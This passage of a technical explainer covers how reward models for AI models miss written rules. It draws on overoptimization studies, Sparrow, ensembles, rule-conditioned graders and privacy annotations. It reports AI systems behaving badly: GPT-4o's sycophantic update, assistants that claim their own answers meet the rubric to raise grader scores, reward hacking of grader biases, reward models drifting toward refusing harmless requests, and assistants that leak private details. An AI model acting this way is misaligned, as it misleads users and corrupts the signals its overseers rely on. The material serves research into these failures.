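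Since the gold model never mislabelled a pair by its own standard, overoptimization doesn't require annotator error. The experiment isolates what a reward model fails to learn from correct labels. It can't show what happens when the labels differ from what the company wants, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. For a rule that takes a lot of judgment to apply, the gap between the labels and what the company wants may be larger than the gap between the reward model and the labels.

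### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model the true scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that the average gain in true score is at most

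σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In practice, p stands for how well comparisons on one prompt carry over to another. For suitable sets of comparisons, an assistant can achieve a gain that grows in the same way, apart from a constant factor.

The smaller of the two terms limits how far the true score can rise. With few comparisons, a larger KL budget can't raise the score and risks overoptimization. With a small budget, extra comparisons add nothing. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend raising the budget in line with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

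Because a logarithm grows slowly, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 10% if p is 1 and the budget is large enough. The formula also suggests that one budget won't suit all topics equally. With p = 1, 100,000 comparisons support about 12 nats, but if only the 200 comparisons about children's doses are relevant to a question on that subject, they support about 6. Training with one value of β for every prompt doesn't account for this difference.

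In this model, the choice of pairs doesn't depend on which answers are better, so the formula doesn't apply to a company that writes pairs specifically to test the pharmacist rule. Earlier calculations showed that a hundred such pairs can teach a reward model more about the rule than many thousands of ordinary ones.

To test the prediction, the researchers trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels from a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each reward model, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n selection could reach with up to 8,192 answers. They also reweighted the same answers by e^(score/β), as in the brand-name example. With clean labels, a curve proportional to √(ln M), plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation. It explained about 95% when they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed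 about a third of them.

For the smallest reward model, a curve based on ln M fitted about equally well, so the diminishing returns are more certain than the curve's exact form. The researchers reweighted answers the assistant had already written rather than training it further. They suggest testing human preferences and actual training next.

### When the reward leaves something out

A reward model may give a rule no weight at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when a machine's goal includes only some of the attributes a person cares about. In the paper's example, advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being are equally important for a website, but its recommendation system optimizes only the first two, which are easier to measure.

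The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and space. Suppose the site starts with 3 each for revenue and engagement and 6.4 each for diversity and well-being, a total of 18.8. As the system moves resources toward revenue and engagement, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. The system continues past that point and, if the omitted attributes can't fall below zero, ends with 7.1 for each included attribute, zero for each omitted one, and a total of 14.1. The total rises and then falls, like the gold score in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

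Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such a process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. The reasoning is short. If an omitted attribute were any higher, the machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on something that counts. The result depends on these assumptions:

- All the attributes share a limited resource, so that more of one eventually requires less of another.
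- The machine's goal always increases with each attribute it includes.
- The machine optimizes that goal completely.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which people end up arbitrarily badly off. They must value every attribute, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and, loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction must lead to an impossible or undesirable state.

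Guideline rules meet these conditions only in part. The brevity rule competes directly with thoroughness, but a sentence mentioning a pharmacist is short and needn't displace anything. A KL penalty also prevents complete optimization. In the brand-name example, if long and short answers broke the rule equally often and the reward model ignored the rule, violations would stay at 6% however much the assistant was optimized. Leaving a rule out of the reward model therefore reduces compliance only if following the rule lowers the score or tends to occur in answers that score lower for other reasons. The harm from neglecting any one rule is also limited, because an answer can at worst break it, though the limit may be high for a rule about a child's dose.

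A very small error in the reward can divert an agent that collects rewards over time. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate step or move on to its real goal, after which it must spend a long time somewhere less rewarding. The paper shows that if the reward mistakenly gives the intermediate step a twentieth of the goal's value, the agent's best policy can be to stay there indefinitely. This example is more relevant to long tasks, because an assistant that gets one score for one answer has no such step to repeat.

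Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose, as one remedy, that people regularly revise the goal to cover the attributes that currently matter most. Developers do something similar when they collect comparisons of the latest assistant's answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × ln k to the gold score if a and b stay the same. New comparisons would include more of the long answers that break the brand-name rule, but they would add little evidence about the pharmacist rule unless someone also chose prompts about children's doses.

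### Sparrow with preference rewards alone

DeepMind's work on Sparrow is an example with real annotators and written rules. Glaese and colleagues trained the final assistant using both the preference model and the rule model, and they also trained versions with only the preference reward. To simplify the comparison, none of these versions could search the web or choose among several candidate answers.

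Optimizing for preferences alone made annotators choose the assistant's answers much more often than the untrained assistant's, but it also made the assistant break more rules when annotators tried to provoke it. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, and so did training on conversations in which people or another language model had tried to provoke bad behaviour. The version with both changes had the lowest violation rate, and annotators still clearly preferred it to the untrained assistant.

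As in the brand-name example, preference scores in the first result improved while rule-following got worse. Optimizing the preference model's score on provocative conversations helped the assistant follow the rules, which suggests that the model contained some information about them. The rules were probably weakly encoded, and ordinary questions gave the assistant little practice in situations where they applied. This is an inference, since the researchers didn't publish each rule's weight in the preference model.

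Another possible explanation is that an assistant trained to be helpful engages with more requests, including hostile ones, and so has more opportunities to break a rule. Glaese and colleagues compare their result to earlier findings of a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. They report the violation rate for all the rules together, so their result doesn't show whether preference training made the assistant break most rules slightly more often or a few rules much more often.

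Adding the rule reward doesn't guarantee that each rule gets enough weight. In Sparrow's reinforcement learning, the rule reward was an average over all the rules, as in the formula that selected Sparrow's final answers. DeepMind scaled this average to vary about as much as the preference reward, and a rule that few answers break contributes little to that variation.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. The company's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, so the model had become worse at following a written rule.

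According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, explains more briefly that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

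Adding a new reward can reverse a rule's effect without changing what the old reward model has learned. Suppose the primary reward subtracts 1 point for flattery and a new reward based on user ratings adds 2. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and user ratings have the rest, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.7 points. If the primary reward's share falls to 60%, flattery raises the total by 0.2 points, and training will produce more of it. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

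The incident fits the pattern because the total reward apparently no longer penalized sycophancy enough, optimization then made it more common, and the usual measures failed to reveal this. Evaluations before the release generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results.

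In other respects the incident fits poorly. By OpenAI's account, the primary reward had learned the rule well enough to control sycophancy, and adding other rewards caused the problem. Nothing suggests that the company had too few comparisons about flattery, which can come up in almost any conversation, or that it optimized for too long. The incident therefore supports the claim that optimization can override a rule with too little weight in the total reward, but it is not evidence about rules that rarely come up. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment, and the same update changed the model's use of memory and recent data.

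### What ensembles repair

Developers can train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that the models will make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five reward models trained on the same comparisons. The models differed only in the random numbers that set the starting values of their last layer and the order of the data. The researchers compared three ways of combining the scores:

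- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five scores
- the average minus λ times the variance of the five scores, where λ sets the price of disagreement

As in the work of Gao and colleagues, a larger gold model supplied the labels, but in some experiments the researchers reversed a random 25% of them to imitate human disagreement. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, using the lowest score or the variance penalty caused no overoptimization, but using the average did when labels were noisy. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

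In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models or penalizing variance among the scores reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it without noticeably reducing the gold score. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably limited the improvement. Four or five models were usually enough, since the fifth added little.

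A small calculation shows which errors this method can correct. Suppose five reward models can differ only in how much they penalize an answer for naming a brand, and the correct penalty is 3 points. In the first case, only one model has learned the rule well. In the second, all five apply the same weak penalty.

| | One model learned the rule | All five learned it weakly |
|---|---|---|
| Points for a violation in each model | −2.8, −0.2, −0.1, 0, +0.1 | −0.2 in all five |
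| Average | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Lowest | −2.8 | −0.2 |
| Average minus half the variance | −1.2 | −0.2 |

In the first case, taking the lowest score almost restores the intended penalty, and the models' disagreement is a sign that something is wrong. In the second, no combination of the scores penalizes breaking the rule by more than 0.2 points. Coste and colleagues state that taking the lowest score prevents overoptimization as long as at least one model does not score the answer too high. If every model missed the rule, this condition fails for the answers that break it.

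Reward models trained on the same data are likely to miss the same rare rules. With only 20 informative comparisons, the pharmacist rule's weight was very uncertain. Five models trained on the same 20 comparisons don't reflect this uncertainty, so they may all give the rule nearly the same weight even when that weight is badly wrong. Training each model on a different sample of the data would reveal more of the uncertainty, but Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because reward models trained on less of it perform worse.

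The researchers reversed labels at random. Different reward models can memorize different random errors, and an ensemble can reduce errors that vary between models. On rules that require judgment, however, annotators may all make the same mistake. If they consistently mistake padding for thoroughness, all five reward models can learn that mistake, and their agreement would make it look well supported. Correcting an error that all the models share requires new information.

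### Which rule fails first

Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Coste and colleagues all track overoptimization by plotting a single gold score, averaged over many prompts. The curve shows when answers start to get worse overall, but not which qualities declined first. Some may have been declining long before the average did.

Suppose, in the brand-name example, that long answers have a true quality 0.5 points higher on average, because they contain more of what users need, and that a violation lowers true quality by 3 points. At 1/β = 1, the growing share of long answers raises the true average by 0.19 points, and the extra violations lower it by 0.05. The average answer is therefore 0.14 points better, although violations have increased by a quarter. With stronger optimization the average keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the average would have no reason to stop or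 to look for a problem.

Before any reinforcement learning, a developer can get an early indication of whether optimization will increase violations of each rule. The starting assistant writes many answers to each prompt in a set, a person marks the answers that break the rule, and the reward model scores them all. If answers that break the rule score higher on average than other answers to the same prompt, a little optimization will increase violations. In the example, answers that name a brand average 1.47 points and answers that don't average 0.96. A thousand answers would include about 60 violations, which is enough to make that difference about five standard errors.

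The pharmacist rule would first require the developer to write prompts about children's doses. The result would be less reliable for the grief rule, because the people marking the answers would often disagree about which ones broke it.

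## Giving the grader the rule in words

When a reward model misses a rule, either the comparisons didn't convey the rule or the model couldn't have applied it. One way to tell which is to put the written rule into the grader's input. If the grader then applies the rule, the comparisons hadn't conveyed it. If the grader still fails, it may lack the ability to apply the rule, or the written rule may not settle the case.

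OpenAI's rule-based rewards and Sparrow's rule-conditioned classifier both worked with a few hundred labelled examples, which suggests that when a reward model fails to learn a rule, the comparisons are often at fault. But the developers had fitted both graders to the same rules they later applied. A stricter test uses rules the grader was not fitted to.

### Principles supplied at scoring time

Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RewardAnything*, collected 200 principles about the content, structure, tone, logic and style of answers. They trained a grader on 150 of them and tested it on the other 50. The grader reads a principle, a prompt and a list of answers. It then writes out its reasoning before scoring and ranking the answers.

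To get training labels, the researchers had four large language models judge the answers under the same principle, and kept the part of the ranking that most of them supported. They then used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-8B to reproduce about 4,000 such rankings. They built the test rankings the same way, and two people checked each one. The table shows how often each grader ordered a pair of answers correctly.

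| Grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Skywork, an ordinary reward model | 63.0% |
| Qwen3-8B before this training | 71.3% |
| RewardAnything | 81.9% |
| RewardAnything without written reasoning | 73.9% |
| RewardAnything trained and tested without the principles | 67.4% |

Removing the principles lowered the grader's score by 14.5 points, which supports the view that labels alone convey rules badly. But a company would probably gain less from stating its rules. Here the principle changed from one example to the next, so a grader without it couldn't determine which one applied. A company uses the same guideline throughout, and its reward model can learn from the repetition. Written reasoning also accounts for eight points. An ordinary reward model scores answers without reasoning through them first, which may cause some of its failures.

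Yu and colleagues also used the hard versions of RM-Bench, in which style favours the wrong answer. With a principle that put accuracy above length and presentation, RewardAnything was right 84.4% of the time. Qwen3-8B without the extra training reached 74.4%, and Skywork 52.6%. The researchers gave the other graders the same principle as an instruction, but some of the published figures come from earlier papers. Even so, a general language model that can read the rule seems to be much less affected by length and formatting than a specialized reward model.

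Finally, they trained an assistant with RewardAnything as the only source of reward. They gave the grader a single written principle, which was to favour refusing harmful requests, answering safe ones and offering alternatives gently. After training on 2,000 prompts with no new comparisons, the assistant offered alternatives in more of its refusals. It also wrongly refused slightly fewer safe prompts, so stating the rule changed how the assistant refused more than it changed which prompts it refused.

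### Rules recovered from comparisons

The rules can also come from the comparisons themselves. Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, had DeepSeek-R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning, explain the preferred answer in 256 random pairs from UltraFeedback. The same model turned each explanation into rules and merged the duplicates, which left 1–2% of the original list. During reinforcement learning, a smaller model checks each answer against every rule and replies yes or no. Apart from the KL penalty, the reward is

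learned reward model's score + 10 × share of rules satisfied − 7.5

On AlpacaEval, the trained assistant beat GPT-4 Turbo in 21.6% of comparisons after an adjustment for length, compared with 16.8% for the best assistant trained on the learned reward model alone. On UltraFeedback's own test prompts, the difference was small, 77.2% against 76.1%.

Some of the gain may come from a conciseness requirement that was not one of the extracted rules. Wang and Xiong told the checking model to say yes only if the answer satisfied the rule and was also concise. They tested one variant without this requirement or the scaling by 10, and another that lacked only one of the two (the paper's table and text differ on which). The adjusted win rates fell to 14.5% and 16.5%, no better than without any rules. The extracted list already had a rule about cutting redundancy, but as one of many rules it had little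 weight.

Extraction is also a poor way to find rare rules. In the fictional company's data, 20 comparisons in 100,000 differ on the pharmacist sentence, so a random sample of 256 has about a 5% chance of including even one. The UltraFeedback sample did yield a more general version of the rule, that the assistant should recommend professional consultation when relevant. A checker using that version would accept "see a doctor" and would never require a mention of a pharmacist.

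Yes-or-no checks are not fully stable either. When Wang and Xiong sampled the checking model's reply to the same question 100 times, the more common reply came up about 83% of the time on average. Answering by coin toss would give slightly over 50%. They treat this consistency as a sign of reliability, but a checker can be consistently wrong.

### Choosing rules for each pair

A long guideline creates another difficulty, because most of its rules have nothing to do with any given pair. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, started from 100 safety rules and chose five for each pair. They had a language model with 70 billion parameters score both answers on every rule, then picked the five rules with the highest values of

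difference between the two answers' scores + γ × similarity between the rule and the prompt

where γ sets how much relevance counts. They trained a small model to make this choice directly from the text. For 1,000 new pairs, the small model chose the rules, the large one rated both answers on them, and the answer with the higher average became the winner. An ordinary reward model, Skywork, then trained on these labels without seeing any rules. The method therefore improves the labels and leaves the reward model to infer the rules as usual.

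| RewardBench safety tests | Skywork before | Skywork after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that a model should decline | 77.2% | 91.2% |
| Alarming-sounding prompts it should refuse | 95.5% | 97.4% |
| Alarming-sounding prompts it should answer | 96.4% | 93.2% |
| Overall safety score | 92.7% | 95.1% |

The overall score went up, but the reward model got worse at recognizing harmless requests. The same thing happened when Li and colleagues relabelled 5,000 of Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons. A reward model trained on the new labels was right on 89.6% of the prompts it should answer and 90.1% of those it should decline, compared with 94.0% and 72.8% for one trained on the original human labels.

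A likely reason is that all 100 rules concern safety, and a refusal easily satisfies most safety rules. Picking the rules on which two answers differ most doesn't help if no rule in the pool gives credit for answering. The method shifted the default toward refusal without sharpening the boundary between requests to refuse and requests to answer. Changing the balance of winning and losing refusals would have a similar effect.

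### Human judgments kept in view

Privacy is a harder test, because whether to share a fact depends on who receives it and why. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an assistant to email a logistics officer a list of the families who need extra rations, with each family's size and registration number. Claude Opus 4.7 also included the children's malnutrition measurements, which were in the records but which the officer didn't need.

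In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used language models to build 1,350 such scenarios, keeping only those in which assistants leaked something. For each scenario, annotators read two candidate messages. They marked whether each message leaked sensitive information or omitted something the task needed, chose the better one and explained why. The 599 annotators supplied 3,516 annotations.

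The annotators agreed fairly well about leaks, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For omissions, kappa was only 0.12, although raw agreement was nearly the same, at 76% compared with 78% for leaks. Kappa was lower partly because omissions were rare. Annotators marked them in just 16.5% of messages, and two people who rarely mark anything will often agree by chance.

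The researchers turned these annotations into two kinds of reward. In the first, a language model with no additional training compares two new messages while reading the human annotations of the two original messages for the same prompt, including the explanations. For the second, the researchers trained the same kind of model on people's preferences and leak labels from all the prompts, and it judges new messages without seeing any annotations. They left the explanations out of the training, and also the omission labels because they considered those labels too sparse to learn from.

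They used each reward to train three small assistants. A third reward, from earlier work called CI-RL, checks whether a message contains strings from a list of allowed and forbidden items. Each cell gives the percentages of test messages that leaked, that omitted something, and that did neither.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-3-Nano-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 / 49 / 19 | 75 / 41 / 13 | 56 / 53 / 19 |
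| String matching | 45 / 54 / 24 | 43 / 54 / 26 | 38 / 62 / 22 |
| Annotations learned into weights | 35 / 60 / 26 | 47 / 59 / 18 | 28 / 62 / 26 |
| Annotations kept in view | 41 / 52 / 27 | 41 / 49 / 28 | 29 / 51 / 33 |

Keeping the annotations in view produced the most clean messages for all three assistants, although the lead for Qwen3-4B is too small to mean much with 200 test scenarios. The learned reward reduced leaks more for two of the three, but assistants trained on it withheld more of what the recipient needed. When the researchers added an instruction to protect privacy, the assistants trained with annotations in view also leaked least, and their clean rates were about 10 points higher than with the learned reward.

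The learned reward was never given the labels for omissions, so the comparison doesn't fairly test reading judgments against learning them. It does show how a rule can disappear during training. The researchers left out the labels for omissions because they were rare, and assistants then got higher rewards by saying less. The judges that scored the test messages also read human annotations, so their scores may favour the reward that did the same.

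Using the untrained grader as the reward made the assistants worse when the grader had no annotations, but produced the best assistants when its input included them. The grader's ability was the same in both cases, so it had lacked information. But the annotations were about the specific scenario it was judging and often named the sensitive details, so they left it much less to judge than a general rule about privacy would.

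Reading the annotations also helped stronger models. Among four recent models from Google and OpenAI, it raised average kappa between pairs of judges from 0.47 to 0.71 for leaks and from 0.25 to 0.44 for omissions. The judges still disagreed about which missing details mattered, as people had.

String matching lets a program check something that otherwise takes a lot of judgment, but the check has flaws. Tamber and colleagues found that in 37 of 729 CI-RL training examples, the lists of rewarded and penalized strings contained identical or overlapping text. An assistant can also reveal a secret in different words without triggering a match.

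### Conflicts and vague words

Like annotators, a grader has to settle conflicts that the written rules leave open. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give the example of a student who asks how to get to campus. One answer offers two ways of travelling and mentions the cost. The other recommends a single option in a few words. If the first answer's two advantages are weighted 0.35 each and the second's are weighted 0.15 each, the first wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights reverses the result, and the criteria give no reason to prefer either set.

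To test whether graders detect such gaps, the researchers gave six open models the result of comparing two answers on each of five criteria, so the models didn't have to read or assess the answers themselves. The instructions allowed a winner only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. They ruled out majority voting and required the model to report a conflict as undecided. All six models got every clear case right, but they still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same answer after the order was reversed, that answer was always better on more criteria than the other.

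Models that reason before replying broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments. But reasoning can't supply a priority that the guideline leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol judged full answers under criteria without priorities, it did not state the assumption behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 presentations of verified conflicts.

A grader used for training has to give some score, so it can't leave every conflict undecided. The problem is that its scores then set the company's priorities, and it may score by counting criteria. If it does, a trivial formatting rule would exactly offset the pharmacist rule.

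RewardAnything shows that its grader did better on the hard versions of RM-Bench when the principle it was given put correctness ahead of length. The grader scored 82.5% with a principle to consider only correctness, and 81.6% with one that used length only to break ties. It scored notably lower with principles that gave length and accuracy equal weight. Telling it only to prefer accurate and detailed answers could produce a lower score than telling it only that good responses are preferred. Because the benchmark counts only correctness, a grader that lost points by giving credit for detail was arguably still following its principle.

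Even with a complete set of priorities, someone still has to judge how well each answer meets each criterion. Pan and colleagues applied the same strict rule to people's ratings of answers on separate criteria. Where the rule produced a winner, it contradicted the person's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When they replaced that person's ratings with the average of other people's, the rule contradicted the person's choice 28.8% of the time on the same 2,707 comparisons. People disagreed mostly about how well each answer met the criteria, and annotators applying the brevity rule would disagree about this too.

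Vague terms cause a similar problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a detailed OpenAI rubric for political bias in ChatGPT, which uses terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "valid justification". People from different political traditions understand these terms differently, but a model that applies the rubric has to use one reading. Replacing a group of annotators with one grader can therefore make labels more consistent without making them closer to what the company meant. In the fictional guideline, "needs" in the brevity rule and "depends on it" in the grief rule can also be read in more than one way.

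### What graders reward besides the rule

A grader that has the rule in front of it can still be swayed by other features of an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the score as a sum:

score = true quality + the grader's biases + noise

The grader's biases include favoring long answers, flattery and answers that claim to be good. Optimization can raise the score by exploiting these biases while true quality stays the same or falls, as it can with length in an ordinary reward model.

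Assistants learn to vouch for their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched an assistant's answers for claims to be correct or to meet the rubric. The answers with such claims averaged 0.83 out of 1. When another language model regraded them with instructions not to reward a claim on its own, the average fell to 0.42. The new grader also had to quote supporting text for its scores, so some of the drop may come from stricter grading overall. An answer could pass a check for brevity in the same way, by claiming to be as short as the question allows.

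Developers have some partial defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random subset of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the assistant can't settle on one way of scoring well with the grader. Removing 30–50% of the criteria worked best. A separate judge's scores on unfamiliar tests rose by up to 3% on a medical benchmark and 7% on a research one, so most of the problem probably remains. Graders can also judge criteria one at a time, which earlier work recommends to keep a good impression on one criterion from affecting the scores on the others. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows this recommendation in its main tests.

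### Which of the four rules each method could rescue

None of these studies used the fictional guideline, so the table is an inference from their results. It assumes that the company adds its own rules wherever a method needs a list of rules. The list rule hardly needs these methods, since ordinary comparisons already convey it.

| Method | List rule | Pharmacist rule | Brevity rule | Grief rule |
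|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule stated at scoring time | Yes | Yes | Partly | Clear cases only |
| Rules extracted from comparisons | Yes | No | Partly | No |
| Rules selected to label each pair | Yes | Probably | Partly | Unlikely |
| Annotations kept in view | Yes | Yes | Probably | Partly |

The pharmacist rule should gain most from being stated, because a grader can check it as easily as an annotator can. Selecting rules for each pair could also help, because the answers clearly differ on this rule whenever only one mentions a pharmacist. If the label then followed the rule nearly every time, the earlier estimate for consistent labels suggests that the company's 20 comparisons might be enough. The other four selected rules could still outweigh it.

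Even after stating the rule, the company would have to write more questions about children's doses, because they would be just as rare in training. If 0.2% of 31,000 training prompts concern children's doses, the assistant will be trained on about 62 of them. If it writes four answers to each prompt and mentions a pharmacist in 5% of its answers, only about a dozen of those prompts will at first produce an answer for the grader to reward.

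A written brevity rule should correct a reward model that has learned to prefer length, because a grader can at least check whether a paragraph adds anything. However, the rule doesn't include how much a particular user already knows. Annotations of similar answers to the same question would supply some of that information, but they would have to be collected for every training prompt.

The wording of the grief rule is enough to decide the cases of the pension application and the daughter who only wants to talk, but not the case of the eulogy. If annotators disagreed about the eulogy prompt, their explanations will contain good reasons on both sides, and a grader that reads them will still have to score one answer higher.
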